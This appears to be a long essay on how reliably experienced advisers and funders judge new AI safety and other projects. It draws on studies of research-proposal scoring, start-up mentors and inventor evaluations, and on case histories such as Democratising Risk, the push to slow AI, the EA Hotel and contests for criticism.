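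Some critics want the effective altruism movement to decide collectively how to spend its donors' money. The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer proposed that it do so within five years, starting with experiments on small sums. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* calls large-scale democratic control of funds "at best confused and at worst highly destructive". Plant, a prominent critic of concentrated power, largely agrees that donors should decide how to spend their own money, and accepts that they can refuse to fund a project. Plant would make only shared institutions, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, answer to members.

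Having more funders helps, but it also adds a risk. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* argues that it is absurd to expect any grantmaker to identify every project worth funding. A reader replied that having many separate grantmakers makes it more likely that one of them will like a harmful project.

Funders could reduce this risk by telling one another what they know, but that can also turn one funder's opinion into everyone's. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked why several well-regarded organisations still needed money. A grantmaker at Coefficient gave some innocent explanations, such as a queue of renewals, but also said that "specific information" made them doubtful about some of the groups the other fund had supported. A reader suggested passing on the reasons.

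If Coefficient has doubts because a founder misled an earlier funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund needs to know that, and can check the claim itself. But if the Fund hears only that Coefficient has doubts, and withdraws because of them, the founder loses the second opinion the Fund was supposed to provide.

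## How well do experienced people judge new projects?

The damage gatekeepers do depends on how often they are wrong. If experienced people nearly always recognise a bad project, founders lose little by deferring to them. The direct evidence from AI safety is thin and concerns research proposals, not organisations or campaigns. The evidence on inventors and start-up founders is better, because researchers could find out what happened to the projects.

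### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The most useful AI safety study on this question is *TASTE*. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models can judge research proposals, so they needed human judgements for comparison. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 135 short proposals for AI safety experiments in answer to 45 research questions. They then recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

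Four researchers read each proposal and scored it from 1 to 5, where 5 meant comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and could revise their scores afterward.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better, compared with the 50% expected by chance. None of the ten agreed with the others more than 61% of the time.

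Discussion raised agreement between researchers from different pairs only for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Overall agreement after discussion was 49%. Averaging two discussion partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversations seem to have helped in a way that averaging did not. But the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so some of the improvement could be luck.

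People are most likely to quote the study's 77% figure, which Baig and colleagues give as an expert's accuracy on their final test. For that test they kept only the clear cases, where a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, because one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 eligible pairs. This left 92 pairs.

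To estimate how often another expert would agree with the first researcher, they used scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first. For each proposal, they picked one of those two researchers' scores at random. The same proposal scored higher in 77% of the 85 pairs they could check. A more common method, which compares only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% agreement but covered just 50 of the 92 pairs. With a sample of 85 pairs, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't.

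So the 77% agreement rate applies to proposals that someone already thought were far apart in quality. The 53% rate is closer to what a founder with an ordinary proposal can expect.

Agreement is also different from accuracy. Suppose two people each pick the better proposal with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

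If researchers made mistakes independently, agreement of 53% would mean that each person is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean about 87%. But researchers who share the same mistakes will agree more often without being right more often. Baig and colleagues had no results from the proposed experiments, so they could only check judgements against other judgements.

The researchers also spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, according to a commenter's calculation under *TASTE*. The commenter doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. It probably isn't, but a busy adviser who gets a one-page summary from a stranger may not spend any longer.

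### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found it confusing. In 9% one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. A founder can address all of these by writing more clearly or asking an adviser to explain an objection before acting on it.

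Other disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations or how future AI systems would behave. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. One researcher liked a plan to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. After talking it over, they understood each other's reasons but kept their original favourites.

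The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study showed little sign of marking down unusual ideas, which is a common worry about experienced reviewers. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more novel, and the models' answers correlated positively with the researchers' preferences, at between 0.36 and 0.51. The researchers also tended to prefer the proposals that the models thought a small team was less likely to finish. This evidence is indirect because models judged the novelty, and the researchers risked nothing by preferring an ambitious plan. A grantmaker who might have to explain a failure could be more cautious.

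A small trial in a real selection process gives another reason for doubt. In December 2025 Baig and colleagues had an AI system write 40 proposals, chose the two they liked best, and entered them for a research fellowship run by Anthropic. The selectors didn't know that an AI had written them. They ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last, although three people with similar experience in the field had picked it from the 40. Baig and colleagues rightly call the trial anecdotal.

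A founder with no contacts might ask an AI model instead. The best model in the August 2026 study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and most models did no better than chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs where the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. Another commenter objected that the human researchers, unlike the models, had been able to talk to each other. One of the researchers behind the study agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of people after a discussion.

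### Can anyone tell which projects help?

Someone could be excellent at recognizing strong proposals and still not know which projects make a catastrophe less likely. Brinkman and co-authors call this problem "hidden failure" in *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*. A company whose product nobody wants eventually runs out of money, but a safety project can have users, citations and years of funding while achieving nothing or making things worse, and its staff may never find out.

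The post opens by claiming that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. This paraphrases a vaguer statement on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where Karnofsky said he tended to think the odds were only slightly better than even, and less favourable than 51 to 49. The post adds that Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, in 2025 for similar reasons.

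Karnofsky was talking about the final effect of work on a huge and uncertain problem. He may still be very good at spotting a badly designed experiment. But if he is this unsure about his own work, a founder should be wary of any adviser who is sure about the final effect of somebody else's. An adviser's specific warnings are more reliable, for example that an official has already rejected the same proposal twice.

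Experienced people also disagree about what went wrong in the past. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 whether the field had made any big mistakes. There was no consensus. Some said the field had neglected policy, some said it had advocated a pause in AI development that they considered unhelpful, and others thought its support for leading AI companies had fuelled a race. A founder planning a campaign for a pause could have heard opposite advice from two people in this group. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and several interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from the institute took part.

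### Business ideas at MIT

Business success is much easier to measure. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a free mentoring service for people connected with the university who want to start a company. When a founder joins, the staff write a short summary of the idea in a standard style and send it to all active mentors, on average more than 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives. The mentors decide from the summary alone whether to express interest in working with the founder, and they do so for fewer than 5% of the ventures they read about.

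*Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) compared how many mentors were interested in each of 652 ventures with whether the venture later had regular sales. The founders never learned how many mentors were interested, which makes this an unusually good test. In most settings, a favourable judgement brings money and encouragement, which help the project succeed and make the judge look right. AI safety funders have this problem when they compare the projects they supported with the ones they turned down.

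Overall, 22.4% of the ventures reached the market. Ventures that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so, which means about 26 successes in every 100 ventures instead of 22. The mentors therefore had some ability to predict which ventures would succeed, but a founder who got a lukewarm response had little reason to give up.

The mentors' accuracy also varied greatly by industry. They could pick out better ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, especially when the idea came from academic research or the founder had filed for a patent. Their interest did not reliably predict success in consumer products, websites, apps or business software. The version published in 2020, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, found the same difference among 537 ventures that 251 experts had judged.

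Among AI safety projects, a technical research proposal seems closer to a medical device, because a reader can check the method against earlier work, while a video series seems closer to an app, because its success depends on how an audience reacts. If so, advisers' forecasts are least reliable for public campaigns, where worries about bad first impressions are strongest. Nobody has tested this analogy.

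Scott and colleagues also found that much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. Interest from mentors without doctorates predicted success, while interest from those with doctorates did not. This doesn't prove that specialists are worse judges, because there were few of them for any given venture. Scott and colleagues suggest that the mentors did well as a group because they were numerous and had varied backgrounds, which would not be true if a founder asked three senior researchers from the same office.

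### Canadian inventors and advice to stop

The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, evaluated more than 13,000 inventions and product ideas between 1976 and 2000. For a fee (about $185 in the mid-1990s), an analyst rated an idea on 37 characteristics and told the inventor whether to continue. These analysts had advantages that AI safety advisers lack. They did the job full time, followed a fixed procedure and could compare each idea with a large library of past reviews.

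*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) checked what had happened to 559 of the ideas. The analysts had ranked them well, in that the ideas they preferred reached the market more often. But their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and too close to certain success or certain failure. Åstebro and Koehler attribute this to the analysts concentrating on the details of each case and neglecting how rarely new products succeed. Åstebro has since told HEC Paris, a business school, that the analysts' optimism was worst when uncertainty was high.

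Simple formulas often do at least as well as experts. Åstebro and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which 51 experienced venture capitalists predicted how early-stage projects would turn out. On average, the venture capitalists were right between 17% and 40% of the time, while a formula that gave every factor equal weight was right 60% of the time. In *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, Åstebro and Elhedhli modelled the Canadian analysts' method by counting an idea's good and bad features separately. Their model correctly predicted 86% of outcomes for ideas it had not been fitted to.

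A figure like 86% should be compared with the accuracy of making the same prediction every time. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) studied 1,091 inventions, of which only 7% to 9% reached the market. Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right more than 90% of the time, but their predictions would have been useless. Similarly, if few AI safety projects do serious harm, an adviser who approves every project will have an excellent record until one of them does.

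Returns were also very uneven. Of the 75 inventions in that sample that reached the market, 60% lost money, but six had returns above 1,400%. An analyst who judged nearly every idea correctly but rejected those six would have missed much of the value. Academic reviewers can also miss exceptional work. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) studied medical papers that became highly cited after journals had rejected them. If a few AI safety projects do most of the good, advisers' average accuracy matters less than how they judge those few. The same applies if a few very bad projects do most of the harm.

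*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, a 2007 study by Åstebro and colleagues, found that 29% of inventors kept spending money on their inventions after being advised to stop, and 51% kept spending time on them. The survey covered 780 inventors, according to *Ideas Aren't Everything*, an article in the magazine The Long and Short. After the bad news, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Inventors who had already spent more also spent more afterwards, and someone who had put in $10,000 typically put in another $10,000. Inventors' overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference.

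Most of the inventors stopped spending money, so the advice had an effect. But those who carried on were disproportionately optimists, the people the unilateralist's curse describes. A founder who ignores good advice and publishes something dangerous puts other people at risk, whereas an inventor who ignores it mainly wastes their own savings.

Adomdza found in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* that inventors who had already spent more time on an invention gave less weight to advice to stop. A founder who wants to be able to accept a "no" should ask before doing most of the work. Connor Leahy is an exception, since he changed his mind after building his copy of GPT-2.

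### Useful advice from poor forecasters

An adviser who can't predict which projects will succeed may still improve them. Sariri (2025), in *The Economics of Advice*, studied 253 technology start-ups in a programme where 192 investors acted as mentors. Every eight weeks the mentors helped each founder choose three objectives, and some then volunteered several hours to help.

Promising start-ups might attract more mentoring and would probably have done better anyway. Sariri therefore used differences in mentoring time that came from clashes in mentors' personal schedules. An extra hour of mentoring made a start-up 3% more likely to raise more outside money than the median start-up in its field, and 1% more likely to be in business four years later.

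Founders wanted to build their product and raise money, but mentors typically advised them to do less and learn more through cheap research and market tests. Investors who put in their own money, most of whom had run companies, were more likely than professional venture capitalists to help founders design and run those tests. Similarly, an experienced campaigner could suggest that a founder planning safety videos show two versions to a small audience first, even if the campaigner doesn't know whether the series will work.

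But Sariri measured funding and survival. A mentor who helped a harmful safety project raise money and stay open would count as a success by those measures. In Brinkman's equation, this is evidence that advice can increase adoption, but not evidence about whether effectiveness is positive. The programme also dropped any start-up that no mentor volunteered to help, so its mentors selected start-ups as well as advising them.

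### Does skill at predicting success carry over to harm?

None of these studies tested whether experts can recognise a harmful project. The Canadian analysts judged whether a product would sell. The ten safety researchers judged whether a proposal was good, but a good proposal may still do harm by revealing a dangerous method.

Some warnings about harm report facts and don't depend on forecasting skill. For example, an adviser may recognise the missing step of a dangerous technique, or know that another team is about to publish. Poor results from start-up mentors are no reason to ignore such warnings, but they give more reason to doubt predictions about how large numbers of people will react, such as a claim that a campaign will turn politicians against AI safety.

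Åstebro and Koehler explain the Canadian results by arguing that people who judge each case by its details tend to overestimate the chance of rare outcomes. Success was rare in Canada, so the analysts were too optimistic. If serious harm from safety projects is also rare, the same habit would make advisers too pessimistic, because they would focus on a vivid story about how a campaign could backfire instead of how often campaigns do. If harm is common, they would tend to underestimate it.

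Åstebro and Koehler recommend basing forecasts on how often similar projects have succeeded. An adviser could estimate the risk of harm in the same way, by asking how many of the last twenty similar projects did harm before considering how this one differs. In AI safety, however, the adviser would usually rely on memory, and people remember one public embarrassment better than nineteen projects that did no damage.

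Advisers may also learn less from experience than investors, who eventually find out whether a company failed. An adviser may spend ten years talking founders out of projects and earn a good reputation while getting very little feedback on whether the advice was right.

On this evidence, founders have some reason to heed advisers' preference for one plan over another, particularly if the advisers have varied backgrounds and have discussed the details. Founders have less reason to trust advisers' estimates of the probability of success or harm, because even trained analysts with a library of past cases got those wrong. A brief verdict from one person who skimmed a summary deserves very little weight unless that person gives good reasons.

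### A record of advice and outcomes

To find out how well AI safety advisers judge harm, someone would have to record their forecasts before the results were known. Each adviser would read the same plan and separately estimate the chance that it would do serious harm, the chance that it would achieve its aim, and how confident they were. Whoever ran the study would also record the advisers' reasons, any changes the founder made, and whether the project went ahead. After two or three years, people who hadn't seen the forecasts would assess what happened.

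The record would have to be fairly large. Suppose it covered 200 projects, ten of which did harm. If advisers had warned about eight of those ten, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The estimate of their false alarm rate would be much more precise. If they had also warned about 30 of the 190 harmless projects, the true rate would probably lie between 11% and 22%. A funder as large as Coefficient could collect enough cases within a year or so to learn how often advisers warn about harmless projects, but it would need much longer to learn how often they miss harmful ones.

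If founders cancelled their projects on advice, there would be no outcomes to compare with the advisers' forecasts. Researchers could partly address this by following founders who carry on regardless, although the Canadian results suggest that they will be unusually optimistic. They could also keep the forecasts from the founders, as MIT did. That would be acceptable for a reading group or a software tool but indefensible for a project that advisers thought could cause a catastrophe, so the most important judgements would remain the hardest to check.

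Assessing the outcomes would cause arguments too. A campaign might win a new law and also make the subject more partisan, and assessors could disagree for years about which mattered more. It would help to have advisers predict specific events, such as whether a named committee will still meet the campaigners a year later. These events are narrower than "harm", but people can check whether they happened.

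Baig and colleagues share the researchers' scores, comments and confidence ratings from *TASTE* with other AI safety researchers on request, but the data doesn't cover what happened when anyone tried the experiments. The fellowship that received their two AI-written proposals could compare its selectors' rankings of 74 proposals with the projects' results, since the projects last only four months. This would show whether the selectors' favourites did better than the proposals they only just accepted. Funders may already keep private notes of this kind, but founders can't use them to decide whom to trust unless the funders publish them.

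## Did dissenting and unconventional proposals get a fair hearing?

Advisers who often misjudge projects can still treat founders fairly, and good judges can treat them badly. A proposal gets a fair hearing when people who are open to it judge its content, give reasons, allow a reply and don't punish the founder for going ahead. Five questions make this definition easier to apply:

- Did the people who objected give reasons that were specific enough to answer?
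- Did those reasons concern what the proposal would do, rather than the founder's loyalty or tone, or whom it might offend?
- Could the founder reply, and could a good reply have changed anyone's mind?
- Did anyone without a stake in the answer look at the proposal?
- Did the founder suffer for going ahead?

For the last question, rejecting a founder's next, unrelated project because the first one annoyed people counts as a penalty, but simply declining to fund a project does not.

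Disagreement can look like neglect when people don't voice it. From 2015, Michael Plant met staff at the charity evaluator GiveWell about once a year and argued that it should pay more attention to how happy people say they are. He felt dismissed because the staff's doubts were vague and seemed to change each time. Meanwhile, Luke Muehlhauser at Open Philanthropy had looked into the subject and found the measures poorly tested and the studies unconvincing. He kept reading Plant's work but still disagreed with it. Plant replied that it would have been really helpful to hear these objections at the time.

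Many people reacted separately to each of the three proposals below, rather than reviewing it together as a panel, and some treated it much better than others did.

### A paper that criticised the field

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticized their own field, the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). They argued that its methods were not yet adequate and might even increase the danger. Their main objection was to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which treats the loss of a technologically advanced future as the great harm to avoid. Most people don't share that vision, they argued, so a small group that does should not decide for everyone which risks to take.

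Carla Zoe Cremer described how the paper came about in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Luke Kemp chose because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers engaged with the paper's arguments and improved it, while others accused the pair of bad intentions. Some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the dispute. She did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

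In the comments, one grantmaker promised that the criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" against the pair or their institutions. Another was glad the paper had come out and said that whoever had issued the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". William MacAskill and the head of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, both offered to fund detailed critical work.

A commenter who had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and was about to join Open Philanthropy, compared the warning with the funder's record. Open Philanthropy had steadily supported Cremer's institute at Oxford, and the commenter found it inconceivable that it would stop because of one paper. Open Philanthropy had apparently given Kemp's centre at Cambridge nothing since 2015, so there was no funding to cut. Cremer agreed that she had seen no evidence to justify the scholars' fear, and said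 her own experience of Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite.

But the funders' reassurances covered only their own behavior. Cremer's complaint was mainly about intermediaries who influenced junior researchers' funding and jobs, and who pressured those researchers out of a belief that funders would retaliate. That pressure affects junior researchers just as much if the belief is false.

Some of the hostility may have had better causes. One commenter thought that the paper tried to cover too much and asserted things it should have argued for, and that this explained most of the bad reception. Another objected that it described the philosopher Nick Bostrom as arguing for the need for extreme surveillance. Bostrom had argued that if new technology made the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, such surveillance would be one of the few ways to prevent it, and he was unsure whether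 technology would make it that likely. Cremer replied that what mattered was how readers would take Bostrom's work, which doesn't answer the charge of misreporting it. These were good reasons to criticise the paper or ask for another draft, but they don't justify blocking it to keep funders happy.

The first public account also omitted that Émile Torres, by then a fierce critic of the movement, had worked with Kemp on a very early draft. A commenter called the omission deceptive and asked whether Torres's involvement explained the reaction. Cremer answered that the reviewers she had described knew nothing about the early draft, and that she and Kemp had parted from Torres because they wanted a very different tone and content. She added that Torres's reputation was one factor, because readers might have dismissed the arguments because of the name. If she was right about those readers, they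 would have failed the second test before reading the paper.

Readers judged motives as well as arguments. One reader suspected that Cremer's post was an attempt to win sympathy, then softened this view after her former adviser at Oxford vouched for her. Changing his or her mind was a reasonable response to new evidence, but a critic with no respected friend in the movement would have stayed under suspicion.

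The treatment improved once the paper came out. The post drew more than 300 comments, many of them detailed, and Cremer later wrote that people in the movement had so far been kind to her. In 2024 Cremer and Kemp republished the paper as a 50-page chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The public hearing passes most of the tests, but the private one fails at least the second and the last if Cremer's account is accurate. Outsiders can't check that account because she withheld names to protect people's privacy.

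Her proposals for reform got a weaker response. After the funders' offers, she sent them *EA Structural Reforms*, a list that included protection for whistleblowers, fuller reporting of conflicts of interest, and a separately run foundation to investigate the movement's institutions. By Cremer's account, MacAskill said he was busy and would forward it to his team, and she never heard from anyone again. That fails the first test. But Cremer gave no reasons for the individual reforms in her list, and wrote that she would do so only after "a clear signal that this is worth my time". Each side could reasonably have waited for the other to do more work.

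### Slowing down AI

One of Cremer and Kemp's complaints in the paper was that the field seldom treated stopping a dangerous technology as a realistic option. A commenter singled this out as a sign that they had not done their research. Within a year, another advocate argued for the same idea with much more success.

Before 2023, many people in AI safety were reluctant to discuss slowing AI down and had an awkward relationship with the companies speeding it up. In a post recorded for the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined oil companies and environmental activists as one happy community who went to the same parties. He wrote that AI was like that, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI. Many of the people best placed to judge a campaign against AI companies therefore worked for one or had friends who did, which is a problem for the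 fourth test.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected the objections she had met. One was that if careful companies slowed down, reckless or foreign ones would win the race. Others were that worldwide agreement was hopeless and that regulators wouldn't understand the technology. Another was that safety research might work best just before dangerous systems arrived, so an early delay would waste time. There was also the objection that campaigning would betray friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill the safety community needed. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, had predicted that a push for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites".

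Most of these reasons concern the content, but Katja Grace complained that people used them to end the discussion. The usual answer in her circle was "of course not", and the subject then seemed closed. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo". The same people were very enthusiastic about tackling enormous difficulties in technical safety research. She acknowledged that she had seen only her own part of a large community.

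She also showed that the argument about a race was less decisive than it sounded. In one of her simple models, two sides each decide whether to build a powerful technology. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance of a disaster in which both sides lose 10 units. On average, one side can expect:

| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
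|---|---|---|
| It builds | −6 | −1 |
| It holds back | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, a side should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, copy its rival if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%. In the middle range, if both sides hold back, neither has a reason to start. Grace made up the numbers, and real governments and companies disagree about the risk. But anyone who thinks disaster is likely can't reject a slowdown just by calling the situation an arms race.

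She answered the charge of betrayal by arguing that safety advocates did not owe AI companies their silence. Advocates who feared retaliation, she said, should say "we might get punished" rather than call their own campaign a defection. She also listed valuable technologies that societies had held back out of caution, such as human cloning and nuclear power. She gave a tentative yes to the question of whether a slowdown was wise.

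Grace's essay was well received on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it reached a very high score of 339. A commenter who slightly opposed slowing AI still thought the forum should feature the essay because its arguments were sound. A later reviewer, who had been hesitant about an early draft, ranked it among the most important posts of 2022 and recalled a large shift in strategy around the time it appeared. The same reviewer disliked much of the advocacy that followed, because campaigners often relied on complaints about lost jobs or copyright, which the reviewer thought would count equally against many harmless technologies.

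People who went from discussing a slowdown to campaigning for one describe a harsher reception. Holly Elmore spent a decade as an organiser in effective altruism before founding PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that this work forced her to quit her job at the research group Rethink Priorities and eventually give up a community she loved. Forum moderators also reprimanded her for being upset with the community's members. She took this to mean that "I can't make my case here if it makes people feel bad".

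The job is weak evidence of a penalty, since a research group may have good reasons not to host a protest campaign. The reprimand is harder to judge. Moderators can object to how someone writes without objecting to what they say, and Elmore notes that the forum featured one of her posts that same week. But her message was partly that many of her readers were part of the problem, and a rule against upsetting people restricts that argument much more than it restricts a proposal for a new research programme.

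Some of her opponents had serious arguments. One was that society might get only one chance at a pause, and would waste it by stopping before AI had begun to speed up its own development. Pause supporters answered that a campaign takes years, so people who want a pause later have to start asking now. Both positions depend on political forecasts that experienced people have no proven ability to make.

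Other arguments relied on somebody's authority. In a June 2025 exchange with Elmore in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a forum member guessed that most people in the movement would oppose a pause because they thought it would increase overall risk, and cited the researcher Carl Shulman. Elmore replied that Shulman had recently told her he meant only that unilateral pauses would be bad, which PauseAI did not advocate. If she reported him correctly, readers had been deferring to a view he did not hold.

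Not all of the forum's readers were hostile. EA Forum's *PauseAI* page lists posts in favour of the campaign with scores of 141, 129 and 98, one of them a fundraising appeal. One participant wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that the campaign's strategy was more reasonable than expected, and moved towards supporting it. Critics who had watched videos of protesters chanting that OpenAI "sucks" called the campaign juvenile. People who attend a conference have usually given a proposal more attention than people who watch a clip, but they are also more sympathetic to begin with.

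Funding was scarcer than praise. PauseAI put its total resources since 2023 at about $600,000, while Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 alone. Funders may still have given the case for protest a fair hearing and rejected it. It would be easier to tell if they had published their reasons.

By 2026 slowing AI had supporters inside the AI companies. In July more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he still opposes a general pause.

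Byrnes's prediction that AI researchers would treat advocates of regulation as enemies now looks too pessimistic, at least for the researchers who signed the letter. But they signed after four years of rapid progress, and they asked for much less than PauseAI does. Elmore's position is still a minority one. The signatures also don't show how people would have reacted to a public campaign in 2021, when the evidence for powerful AI was weaker and hardly any politicians had heard of the danger.

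### A free hotel in Blackpool

The EA Hotel opened in Blackpool, England, in 2018 and gave free housing to people working on unpaid projects inspired by effective altruism. A researcher could study there for months without applying for a grant, so people with no reputation could start projects that no funder had approved.

Supporters liked this about the hotel, and critics thought it was dangerous. In the public argument about it, the person about to become the hotel's first long-term resident asked an opponent whether they believed that the bottom 95% of the movement's projects were risky and that people should discourage others from funding them. The resident found this view extreme, and responded by imagining a stranger in a loud bar who describes a project while the music drowns out every word. The resident argued that the listener, having no information, has no more reason to expect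 harm than benefit, so telling the stranger to give up would only cause offence.

Another commenter accepted the story only for people without much power. This commenter expected the typical idea for improving the world to be harmful, but thought people should usually try their ideas anyway because others can step in when one goes wrong. The commenter made an exception for projects with large consequences that a few people could launch alone, such as spreading dangerous information. The two soon suspected that they had misunderstood each other. Both worried about irreversible projects but did not want to discourage projects in general.

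The second commenter doubted that the manager could pick good projects through interviews, and suggested that the hotel refuse irreversible ones. This was useful because it replaced an argument about whether most projects were risky with a rule the hotel could apply. Under that rule, a resident could spend six months studying machine learning, but one planning the first political protest about AI would need to talk to other people first.

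Funders' doubts were partly practical. A bed in Blackpool is less flexible than a grant, and few people with worthwhile projects might be able to move there. Supporters replied that people who work full time on their own projects can often live anywhere, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism had taken more than three months to pay out grants after announcing them. Jonas Vollmer, then at the Effective Altruism Foundation, raised the deeper worry of adverse selection, that good projects would find money elsewhere and the hotel would fill up over time with projects everyone else had rejected.

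How much this matters depends on why the other funders said no. Suppose a fifth of all projects are harmful, and a funder is as accurate as the advisers in the earlier examples, rejecting 84% of harmful projects and 16% of good ones. Then 57% of the projects it rejects are harmful. Among projects also rejected by a second, independent funder with the same accuracy, 87% are harmful, and it would be alarming if a hotel were full of such projects.

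But funders also reject good projects because they can't afford them. The resident doubted that the Centre for Effective Altruism could reliably pick the best 33 projects out of 722. Suppose again that a fifth of the 722 were harmful, and that the centre funded none of those. Of the 689 projects it turned down, 21% would be harmful, compared with 20% of the original list. A rejection from a funder that turns away 95% of applicants is therefore almost no evidence that a project is harmful. The resident had never applied for a grant and didn't expect anyone to pay for self-study, so the hotel may also have drawn people whom funders had never considered.

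The resident added that funders can also act alone on an optimistic judgement, and that experience had not always protected them from the mistakes they feared the hotel's guests would make. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was a possible example, since some people thought it had sped up a dangerous race. Vollmer had said that some of his foundation's projects had probably done harm.

Of the three proposals, the hotel got the most open discussion. Critics gave reasons, supporters answered them at length, and the hotel went ahead. Independent views were harder to find, because the keenest supporter was going to live there and some of the sceptics worked for organisations that the hotel would bypass. The critics' reasons were also more about unconventional projects in general than about what any particular guest planned to do. That was hard to avoid when the hotel had so few guests, but a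 founder can't learn what to fix from a general argument about risk.

### Prizes for criticism

In 2022 the effective altruism movement held a contest with prizes for criticism of it. The contest and the funders' offers to Cremer and Kemp are good evidence that leading people wanted to hear at least some dissent. Open Philanthropy had also funded rival projects such as Probably Good. Cremer herself praised FTX for trying "re-granting", in which a funder lets other people decide where some of its money goes. She had recommended spreading decisions this way, but as far as she knew, FTX kept no data on how well it worked.

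About ten members of the movement, writing anonymously in January 2023, thought that such examples missed the point. They said the movement warmly welcomed shallow criticism, such as a suggestion to rate a certain programme 12% higher, but was much more resistant to deep criticism, such as a claim that its basic assumptions were wrong or that its leaders or donors were a problem. By their account, a contest could attract plenty of entries and still not cover the subjects that people were afraid to discuss.

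Their main example was an entry that warned about conflicts of interest and about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. It won nothing, and FTX collapsed that November. That doesn't show that the judges were unfair, because they had to compare the quality of arguments and could not know which warning would come true. It is more worrying that the writer used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, even though the contest openly invited criticism of the movement.

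The distinction between deep and shallow criticism fits only some of the evidence. Grace's criticism was deep, since she told the field that it had neglected an obvious strategy for years, yet readers rewarded her for it. She wrote as a well-known insider, admitted her doubts, and attacked a habit of thought instead of particular leaders or donors. Cremer and Kemp criticised prominent people's work, and Elmore told readers that they were doing wrong. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the message from that of the manner, but they suggest that people found it easier to hear that their strategy was mistaken than that they or their friends were to blame.

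### Vindicated later, or never heard from again

Even a fair process stops some good projects, so a rejected idea's later success doesn't show that the people who rejected it were closed-minded, though people tend to conclude that. With five independent advisers, for example, the two-objection rule stops 18% of good projects. If an unfair process stops half of them, and one hearing in ten is unfair, then just under a quarter of the good projects that were stopped had an unfair hearing, and honest people rejected the rest by mistake.

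A proposal's later success is therefore only weak evidence that it was treated unfairly. The evidence is weaker still if the facts have changed in the meantime, as they had by the time AI company employees asked for a slower pace, or if people remember selectively, as they do with the historical mavericks. Later failure doesn't show that a proposal got a fair hearing either, so even if PauseAI never persuades a government, its early critics may not have listened properly.

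A better method is to look at what people said at the time. The objections Grace collected in 2022 were mostly about real difficulties, and some may have been correct. But if her account is right, people treated those difficulties as a reason to stop thinking about a slowdown, which would have been unfair even if one had later proved impossible.

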